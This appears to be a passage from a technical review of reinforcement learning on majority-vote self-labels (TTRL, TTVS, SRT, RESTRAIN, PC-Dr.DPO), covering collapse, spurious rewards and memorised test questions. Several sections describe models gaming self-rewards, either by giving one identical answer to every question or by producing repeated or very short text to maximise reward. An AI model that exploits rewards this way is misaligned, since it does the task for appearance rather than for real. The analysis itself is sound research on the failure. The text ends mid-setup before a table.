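Test-Time Variational Synthesis (TTVS), from Bai and colleagues, trains on the test questions and on reworded versions of them. The model first answers the original question several times. If the most common answer appears in between 12.5% and 87.5% of the responses, the model writes several paraphrases that should have the same answer. Training then uses two kinds of vote. One is taken separately for each version, which gets its own update. The other pools rollouts from all the versions, and the most common answer becomes the label for all of them.

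The pooled vote can correct mistakes that depend on how a question is worded, but not mistakes that persist when it is reworded, as most of the remaining errors did in the financial questions that Bahuguna describes. The model also sees the majority answer while it writes the paraphrases, so when that answer is wrong, the model may change the question to fit it. The only check on a paraphrase is a limit on its length.

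The table compares TTVS with TTRL on two of the eight models, in percent:

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.0 | 10.0 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, TTRL | 85.0 | 26.7 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, TTVS | 90.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 48.6 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TTRL | 63.7 | 10.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
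| Llama-3.1-8B, TTVS | 64.9 | 10.0 | 33.5 | 37.3 |

TTVS was clearly better for Qwen3-4B but added little on mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of Qwen's improvement came from training on the paraphrases rather than from the pooled vote. The MATH-500 score was 88.4% with separate votes alone, 86.4% with the pooled vote alone, and 90.3% with both.

The advantage also depends on the limits set for the vote share. With four other pairs of limits, Qwen3-4B scored between 86.2% and 88.7% on MATH-500, much closer to TTRL's 85.0%. Someone with only unlabelled questions couldn't directly determine which pair is best.

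## Why prolonged training on the majority ends in collapse

TTRL made its gains on small sets of questions. Longer training on larger sets usually ends in collapse, where accuracy falls while the model's answers increasingly agree with each other. He et al. attribute this to sharpening, in which training concentrates the model's probability on answers that were already more likely. Their mathematics explains why agreement rises but doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls.

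### How each update favours the leading answer

The derivation starts from the same result as DPO. If *β* sets the penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best model gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/*β*). With majority rewards, *r* is 1 for outputs that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The agreeing outputs are therefore multiplied by *e*^(1/*β*) before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the majority answer had probability *p* in the reference model, its new probability *p*\* is

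$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of *e*^(1/*β*), whether the answer is right or wrong.

In one version of the restaurant problem, the model answers $96 in 40% of samples, gives the correct $108 in 30%, and spreads the remaining 30% over other answers. With enough votes, $96 becomes the label. At *β* = 1, one update raises the odds of $96 from 0.67 to 1.81, and its probability from 0.40 to 0.64. If the updated model becomes the new reference, the next update raises the probability to 0.83.

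| Updates | $96 (the label) | $108 (correct) | Chance that at least one of 8 samples is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 4% |

The last column, pass@8, is the probability that at least one of eight samples is correct. It shows what the model loses when the label is wrong. At the start, eight samples almost always included the correct answer, so a better way of choosing among them could have found it. After five updates, the correct answer has nearly disappeared from the samples.

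The calculation depends on replacing the reference after every update. If the original model remained the reference, the best probability for $96 would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. In practice, a fixed reference offers little protection because researchers use very weak penalties. He and colleagues use no penalty in their default runs. They also tried *β* = 0.005, which makes the factor *e*²⁰⁰, so the majority answer's probability can come extremely close to one even with a fixed reference.

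### What the convergence theorem requires

In Theorem 1, He and colleagues analyze what happens when training repeats this update many times. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. The probability then approaches one geometrically, with its remaining distance from one multiplied by *e*^(−1/*β*) at each update. At *β* = 1, that factor is 0.37.

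The two assumptions aren't enough. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, with each step half as large as the one before, rises every time but never passes 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from *p* to *p*\*. This does guarantee that the probability approaches one, but usually more slowly than the theorem states. If every update covers a fraction *η* (eta) of the distance to *p*\*, the remaining distance to one eventually shrinks by a factor of

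$$1-\eta\left(1-e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

per update. This equals *e*^(−1/*β*) only when *η* = 1, so that every update reaches the optimum, whereas a real training step covers only part of the way. At *η* = 0.1 and *β* = 1, the factor is 0.94 instead of 0.37. Five such partial updates would raise $96 from 40% to only 52%, compared with 99% for five full ones.

Even with full updates, the probability at first approaches one more slowly than the stated rate. In the example, the first update multiplies the distance to one by 0.59 and the second by 0.47, and only later does this factor approach 0.37. The proof uses this limiting value as an upper bound on the factor, but it is a lower bound, so one of the proof's inequalities is reversed. The probability still approaches one because the factor stays below one by at least a fixed amount.

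Experiments on single questions show the same pattern. He et al. trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the votes rose from 7–15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. In another experiment, they trained on 25 problems separately and rewarded the model's confidence instead of agreement with the majority. The greedy answer changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, on only three problems.

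Theorem 1 treats each question alone, as if training on one had no effect on the others. If that were true, single-sample accuracy on the training questions would move toward the accuracy of the original population majority and stay there. In the earlier example, where the chance of a correct sample is 0.6 on 80% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, accuracy would rise from 56% to 80% and not fall later.

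Real training can end above or below this plateau. TTRL raised some models above the accuracy of their original majority vote, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. In a collapse, majority answers change from right to wrong. Both changes are possible because the same weights produce the answers to all the questions.

### SRT and the same answer to every question

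Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this on larger training sets. Their method, SRT (Self-Rewarded Training), uses the same majority reward as TTRL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems and the 17,398 problems in DAPO. Each step used 16 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data.

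The changing labels helped at first because, as the model became more accurate, its votes supplied better labels for the next step. Accuracy peaked at about twice that of the untrained model on all three training sets. With MATH and the older AIME problems, the peak roughly matched that of training with true answers.

On DAPO, accuracy initially rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

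One pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps at 16 questions per step, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every question once. Training on some questions must have changed how the model answered others, because the theorem's mechanism, repeated votes on the same question, can't explain a decline this early.

When accuracy collapsed, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every question.

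A model that gives the same answer to every question gets the full reward of 1 because its rollouts always agree, as in the SeRL run that ended every solution with 0. A model that tries to solve the problems and has an average vote share of 70% gets only 0.7. Once all the rollouts agree, the majority reward does nothing to correct the model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also attributes collapse to trivial solutions like this, which become available when a model supplies its own reward during training.

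Shafayat and colleagues suspect that collapse comes sooner on harder questions, where it is easier for the model to agree with itself than to find the answer. This fits their results, since training collapsed earlier on DAPO than on MATH. Collapse may happen because, when the model's answers to a question vary widely, a common guess such as 0 or 1 can win with only a few votes. Each win could then make the model slightly more likely to give that guess on other questions.

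### Rise and fall across settings and rewards

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Early in training, majority rewards worked as well as or better than rewards based on true answers on three competition tests. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

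They then varied four settings, one at a time:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per question | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, stable for one full pass |
| Questions per update | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; with 64, the most stable training |
| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 and 0.8, unstable label accuracy; at 1.2, longer stability but a lower peak than at 1.0 |
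| Penalty for leaving the starting model (*β* = 0.005) | Collapse delayed by about 40 steps, with more variable training |

The program generates rollouts for 64 questions at once and can use them all in a single update or split them across many smaller ones. The number of questions per update matters because, with many small updates, the later ones rely on rollouts and rewards from an earlier version of the model.

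Using more rollouts for each vote gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but it also made the collapse happen sooner. He et al. suggest that a larger vote strengthens the training signal towards the majority answer. With fewer rollouts, chance changes the label more often, which may slow the reinforcement of any one answer.

When researchers combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They took this as a sign that the limit is fundamental rather than a matter of tuning. The run used a single small model, so the exact number of steps is unlikely to hold elsewhere.

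They also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own probabilities:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level and trajectory-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Repeated text |
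| Probability | High probability for the whole output | Very short outputs |

An entropy-based reward favors repeated text because the next token is easy to predict. A probability-based reward favors short outputs because each extra token multiplies the output's probability by a number below one. A majority reward depends only on the final answer, so neither repetition nor shortness raises it directly. Training with majority voting or self-certainty had not collapsed by the end of one pass, and the labels from these two methods stayed more accurate than those from the other rewards.

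### Why small question sets stay stable

He et al. next trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model made more passes over the smaller subsets.

| Questions | Passes through the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
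| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

He and colleagues repeated the runs for the three smallest sizes with three random seeds and got the same result. Repetition evidently doesn't cause the collapse, since the model was stable after seeing the same 32 questions 600 times but collapsed after little more than one pass through 16,384 questions.

Shafayat and colleagues propose an explanation based on the update rule. On a small training set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a particular question, so the votes are unanimous and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying questions that the model still answers inconsistently, and these continue to push it toward consistency. When they trained a model on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, it ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy remained high.

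He and colleagues also report that training on small sets of questions changes the model less. With 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 it was about twice that. They suspect that training on a few questions mainly changes the answers to those questions and leaves general behaviour intact. One run on 32 questions did not collapse even though almost all of the majority answers were wrong.

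This helps explain why TTRL works on sets as small as AIME 2024 and AMC. He and colleagues compared training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 40 AMC problems with training it on DAPO. With the AMC problems, accuracy rose and levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose and then fell when the model was trained on DAPO.

The boundary between 128 and 512 questions is specific to this model and these problems. TTRL made ten passes through MATH-500's 500 questions and still produced large gains, perhaps because those questions are easier or training was shorter.

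### How long different models last

The model also affects how soon collapse comes. On DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Tulu 3, a version already fine-tuned on instructions, improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a much stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

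Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and the 3B version of OctoThinker outlasted the 8B version by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest the reason is that larger models adapt faster to errors in the rewards, but they did not test this separately.

When reward accuracy is near zero, almost every label is wrong, because a correct label makes all the rewards for its question correct. Unless almost all of the model's majority answers were already wrong at the start, many must have changed from right to wrong during training. This is the clearest evidence that collapse involves more than sharpening the model's answers toward its original majority answer to each question.

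He et al. measure how soon a model collapses by its Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority rewards. They calculated it for seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, then trained each on DAPO with true answers. Models that had taken longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024. The Model Collapse Step can therefore help researchers choose a model for reinforcement learning with true answers. It predicted the gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common alternative that requires no training.

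It also takes less compute than training every candidate in full. With settings chosen to make collapse happen sooner, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true answers. The ranking of the models changed little when the researchers varied the number of rollouts and the number of questions per update.

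The comparison covers only seven models, however, and under the fast settings three collapsed within 22 steps while the other four lasted at least 112. The measure may therefore separate good candidates from poor ones better than it ranks models within either group. Although the training needs no true answers, finding the collapse step does, because He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one the true answer would have given. They nevertheless describe the measure as needing no true answers.

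### Labels fixed before training

LMSI takes its votes once, and ScPO takes them before each round, so an answer that becomes more popular during a round can't become the label in that round. Shafayat and colleagues tested fixed labels in reinforcement learning by taking majority answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and keeping them as labels throughout. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's.

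Fixed labels can't improve with the model, but they discourage it from giving the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" is rewarded only on the questions whose stored label is "1".

Holding the labels constant doesn't prevent collapse if the rollouts are also held constant. He et al. generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, then made 1,024 updates without generating any more. The majority reward reached its maximum, but accuracy fell to zero on all three tests. They present this as confirmation of their formula for the best model. The formula predicts the maximum reward, but not the loss of accuracy on other problems.

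Methods with few rounds also stop before the period in which SRT collapsed. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* followed Gemma 3 4B through three rounds of preference training on its own outputs. The table shows its results on KK, a reasoning test:

| Rounds | Correct on one attempt (pass@1) | Correct at least once in 32 (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
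| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The model became much better at answering correctly on the first attempt, but with 32 attempts it solved about as many problems as before. We would expect this from mild sharpening when the favoured answers are mostly right. After three rounds the model could still produce the correct answers, but it had learned to solve few new problems, and each round added less than the one before.

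The longer reinforcement learning runs, the less varied a model's outputs become. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority rewards lowered the model's uncertainty about the next token faster than rewards based on true answers did. But low uncertainty is an unreliable warning sign of collapse. Base models started with higher uncertainty than fine-tuned ones and still collapsed sooner. After collapse under SRT, the text was close to random even though the final answers were nearly identical.

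### Keeping the early gains

Stopping training before the collapse can keep most of the improvement. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to find a good stopping point.

They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, measuring difficulty either by the untrained model's accuracy or by its vote share, which needs no answer key. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on the whole set. Three passes through a third of the questions take as many steps as one pass through all of them, so shorter training doesn't explain the stability.

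Choosing a stopping point without labels is harder. The majority reward rises both before and after accuracy peaks, so it can't show where the peak is. The sudden jumps in reward and KL divergence are visible without labels, but in the SRT run they appeared only when accuracy was already falling.

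## What accuracy gains say about the quality of the labels

A rise in test accuracy after training on majority answers is only weak evidence that most of those answers were right, unless other experiments rule out other causes. Models have also improved after training on labels that were almost all wrong, and even on random rewards.

### Training on wrong majorities

He et al. picked 32 DAPO questions on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model on these questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of eight rollouts. At a few early steps, one or two of the majority answers were correct. After step 100 none were, and the model's rollouts increasingly agreed on the wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

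If training on only 32 questions changes little else, accuracy on the other tests should stay about the same. It is hard to tell what the model learned from those questions without a comparison run that used them with random or format-only rewards.

The 25 single-question runs by He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about label quality, although they rewarded low entropy, a measure of confidence, rather than agreement with a vote. Three greedy answers changed, two from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong. For the two that improved, the highest-reward output was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong.

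He and colleagues then trained the model on six questions, one at a time, for which the highest-reward output was mostly wrong. The greedy answers to two questions outside the training data changed from wrong to correct. These were the two questions that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they are not a fair sample of unseen questions. The model already tended to be more confident in its correct outputs on both, so any training that made it more confident in general might have corrected the greedy answers.

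### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how little information a reward needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a large set of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward. One reward used majority labels, taken from 64 samples per question before training. Another used incorrect labels, for which they kept only the questions whose majority answer was wrong. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

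| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | +29.1 points |
| Matching the majority answer | +27.1 |
| Matching a wrong majority answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Training on only the wrong majority answers produced a gain just 3.0 points smaller than training on all majority answers. For this model and test, the large gain from majority voting is therefore very weak evidence of how many labels were correct.

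Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with rewards based on the true answers, and incorrect or random rewards left the Llama models about the same or made them worse. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, not on the others. However, Zuo and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score by 15.1 points with TTRL, so the method can work outside the Qwen family.

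Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 "incorrect" labels and found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. They filtered the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks, which removed 16.4% of it.

The same model trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the answer format. Wrong labels are therefore more harmful than the original experiment suggested, but a model trained on them can still learn what a format-only reward would teach it.

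### Where the gains could come from

At least four causes could raise accuracy, and they predict different results on other models and on new questions:

| Cause | Other model families | Questions newer than the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the answer format | Gains wherever the untrained model formats answers badly | Gains remain |
| Using an existing habit more often | Gains only if the model has a habit that helps | Gains remain if the habit helps there too |
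| Recalling memorised test questions | Gains only if the model saw the test in training | Gains disappear |
| Learning from correct labels | Gains wherever enough labels are correct | Gains remain |

Learning the format explains part of the effect. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the format-only reward produced nearly half the gain from true answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training should at least beat giving the model a few worked examples in its prompt. But format can't be the only cause, since OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and still gained little from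 anything but true answers.

Shao and colleagues identified one helpful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Before this training, starting the model's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, so the results for both families match the prediction.

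The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, so it is less clear why they would strengthen a habit. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 20% limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach the limit in either direction, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in that token's probability but not increases, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether this bias provides a useful training signal.

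### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, so it had probably seen many of them during its initial training. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3. He and colleagues measured gains on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 after training Qwen3-1.7B on wrong majorities. Both tests are older than the model, so memorisation could have contributed to the gains.

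On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models that Shao and colleagues tested, rewarding true answers had a clear advantage. All the other rewards, including majority answers, changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. Less memorisation would explain the smaller gains on AIME 2025, although each test has only 30 questions.

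Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random and wrong-majority rewards produced small, unstable gains at 5 steps that faded at 10. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers and so carried more information than a 0 or 1. Long arithmetic may also benefit less than competition mathematics from habits such as writing code.

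*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model, but it treats every question whose answer changed from wrong to correct during training as leaked. This assumes that memorisation caused the change, which is what the paper is meant to test. Better formatting could also have corrected the answers.

Memorisation doesn't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One early version from mid-training, the stage that adds more specialised data, started at 13.5% accuracy. Random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8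 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step and give the answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn to solve particular problems from meaningless text, so the training must have strengthened something it could already do. Mao and colleagues note that this ability may be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

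### How correct labels can outweigh wrong ones

Even if many labels are wrong, the correct ones may account for part of a gain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines how the labels in a batch combine. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the model's weights, and the update follows the sum of these gradients. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

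The harm from wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the model in a shared direction. Let *R* be the size of the part of the error that points away from the true-label update, relative to the size of that update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g},$$

where *B* is the number of questions in the batch and *ε* is the share with wrong labels. The typical gradient size is *s*, and *ρ* measures how well gradients from different questions align. The subscript *e* marks the errors and *g* the gradients from true labels.

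Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the two gradient sizes are equal, and *ρ* for true labels is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, *R* is 0.22 with a batch of 256 questions and 0.06 with 4,096. If the errors align as well as the true gradients do, *R* never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

In five Qwen and Llama models, the errors from majority labels were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. On average, the majority update pointed in the same direction as the true-label update. Wilson and colleagues then reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, which left the average direction unchanged. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse by output length, the cosine between the two directions fell from about 1 to 0.29.

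This can explain why a mixture of right and wrong labels works, but not why 32 questions with almost no correct labels led to gains. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when a model keeps returning to the same questions.

In their training runs, accuracy with 64 votes reflected label quality better than single-sample accuracy did. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true labels. Its accuracy with 64 votes rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, but by 9.9 with true labels. Both types of label made single answers more reliable, but the true labels corrected many more of the model's most common answers.

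Zhu and Kang found a similar difference when they allowed several attempts per question. The model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, while training on correct labels raised the score. Replacing 10% of the correct labels with wrong ones lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, so two training runs can reach similar accuracy even when one used a substantial number of wrong labels.

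Longer training can make the label errors more visible. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true labels, majority labels, and majority labels with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority labels, test accuracy rose and then fell, as usual. Removing the wrong ones kept it stable, as Guo and colleagues also found with CoDA. Label accuracy started falling before test accuracy did, so measuring it directly gave an earlier warning.

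### Controls for a convincing study

To show that majority labels improved a model because they were correct, a study needs several comparisons:

- A run with random rewards measures how much the model improves without any information about correctness.
- A run with format-only rewards measures the gain from learning to present answers properly.
- Tests on several model families show whether the gain depends on one family's habits or training data.
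- Questions newer than the model rule out memorised answers.
- Label accuracy, measured throughout training against a carefully checked answer key, shows how many labels were actually correct.

Each comparison also needs several repetitions because random-reward results vary so much between runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of these gains as unresolved, partly because existing studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

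Several 2026 studies used some of these controls. Zhu and Kang included a format-only run, rechecked their labels and tested on AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which are newer than their model. However, all their mathematics runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mao and colleagues used random rewards, new problems and several model families, but they did not train on majority answers. Wilson and colleagues compared gradients in two model families, but their full training runs used one Qwen model and an old test.

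The 2025 experiments by Shao and colleagues come closest to the full set. They used majority, random and format-only rewards, three model families and a new test. However, some of the labels they treated as incorrect were correct, and the new test had only 30 questions.

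## Methods that discount or check doubtful majorities

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to limit the harm from training on wrong majority answers. RESTRAIN and PC-Dr.DPO reduce the influence of split votes, which a new set of samples could easily overturn. EVOL-RL keeps the model's solutions varied so that correct minority answers don't disappear. Other methods check the majority answer against the answer to a reworded question, another model's answer or a verifier's output. These checks can correct the vote only if they don't repeat its mistakes.

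### Weighting every answer by its votes: RESTRAIN

Yu and colleagues designed RESTRAIN for questions on which the model does produce the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often. RESTRAIN treats each distinct answer as the label in turn, computes the GRPO loss for each, and adds up the losses with weights that favour frequent answers. For an answer with vote share *f*ⱼ, the weight is

$$w_j=\frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_{l} g(f_l)},$$

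where *g* is a bell-shaped curve whose width, *σ*, controls how quickly the weight falls as the vote share drops. In the restaurant problem, a curve centred on a vote share of 1 with *σ* = 0.5 gives weights of 58% for $108, 25% for $96 and 17% for $100. Adding up the advantages with these weights shows how each rollout's probability would change:

| Final answer | Votes out of 8 | Advantage in TTRL | Advantage with weighted answers |
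|---|---|---|---|
| $108 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.24 |
| $96 | 2 | −1.29 | −0.38 |
| $100 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.46 |

The update is about a third as strong but in the same direction. If $96 were correct, the correct solutions would still become less likely, though more slowly. The weighting matters more when the vote is close. If the top answer had three votes, the runner-up two and three others one each, the runner-up's advantage would be −0.03, compared with −0.77 in TTRL.

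RESTRAIN adds two other safeguards. If the top answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, all rewards become zero and every advantage drops by 1, so all the rollouts become less likely. RESTRAIN also multiplies each question's loss by a weight based on the untrained model's vote share. ScPO's margin weight has a similar purpose, but RESTRAIN's weight stays fixed, so a question can't gain influence just because training has made its answers more uniform.

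Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO questions, then removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the mathematics column is the average of four tests.

| Training signal | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | GPQA Diamond | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.3 | 58.3 | 32.2 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 59.4 | 33.6 | 42.2 |
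| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 80.9 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| RESTRAIN without answer weights | 33.0 | 59.3 | 33.7 | 37.5 |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty | 40.8 | 56.4 | 33.0 | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN without question weights | 46.3 | 63.8 | 37.0 | 47.7 |
| True answers | 49.0 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN scored only 0.4 points below training with true answers overall, but 2.9 points below it on the mathematics tests. The overall gap was smaller because of the two tests outside competition mathematics. With OctoThinker, RESTRAIN scored 3.8 points below training with true answers overall, but 5.2 points above TTRL.

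Without the answer weights, training collapsed and the model ended up slightly worse than before. The question weights made no difference on mathematics. Skipping the questions with very scattered votes worked about as well as leaving out the penalty, so the benefit came from making the rollouts on those questions less likely. Doubling the penalty or raising the vote threshold to five lowered accuracy, and these settings would be hard to choose without labelled problems.

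RESTRAIN gets all its information from the votes, so a wrong answer that nearly every rollout shares gets almost all the weight, just as a correct one would.

### Smaller updates where votes are split: PC-Dr.DPO

Wang and colleagues, who separated population-majority bias from finite-rollout variation, designed PC-Dr.DPO to address only the variation. At each step, it forms preference pairs from rollouts that reached the chosen answer and rollouts that didn't. Let *ν* be the probability that the DPO formula assigns to a pair's preferred order. For a question with *N* pairs and vote share *κ*, the loss is

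$$\mathcal{L}=-\beta_x\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}\right),\qquad \beta_x=\beta_{\text{base}}\,\kappa.$$

A pair's weight is proportional to *ν* raised to the power 1/*β*ₓ, and its push on the model is proportional to 1 − *ν*. A low vote share makes *β*ₓ small, which shifts weight to high-*ν* pairs, which the model already ranks in the preferred order. These pairs push the least, so the update weakens. For two pairs with *ν* of 0.8 and 0.4 and a base *β*ₓ of 1, the combined push is 0.33 if the vote is unanimous and 0.22 if the top answer has a quarter of the votes.

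The reference model is the model from the previous step, so at the start of each step every pair has *ν* = 0.5 and all weights are equal. The vote share therefore affects only the gradient updates after the first in each step. It still seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues held *β*ₓ constant, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

The method also caches the rollouts for a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, PC-Dr.DPO discards the new pairs and fine-tunes the model on the cached rollouts. Removing the cache lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. The cache stops later mistakes from replacing a correct answer, but it also preserves a wrong answer if all the rollouts once agreed on it.

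Like TTRL, PC-Dr.DPO trains on the test questions without their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for the untrained model, TTRL and PC-Dr.DPO, in that order. A dash marks a run that collapsed.

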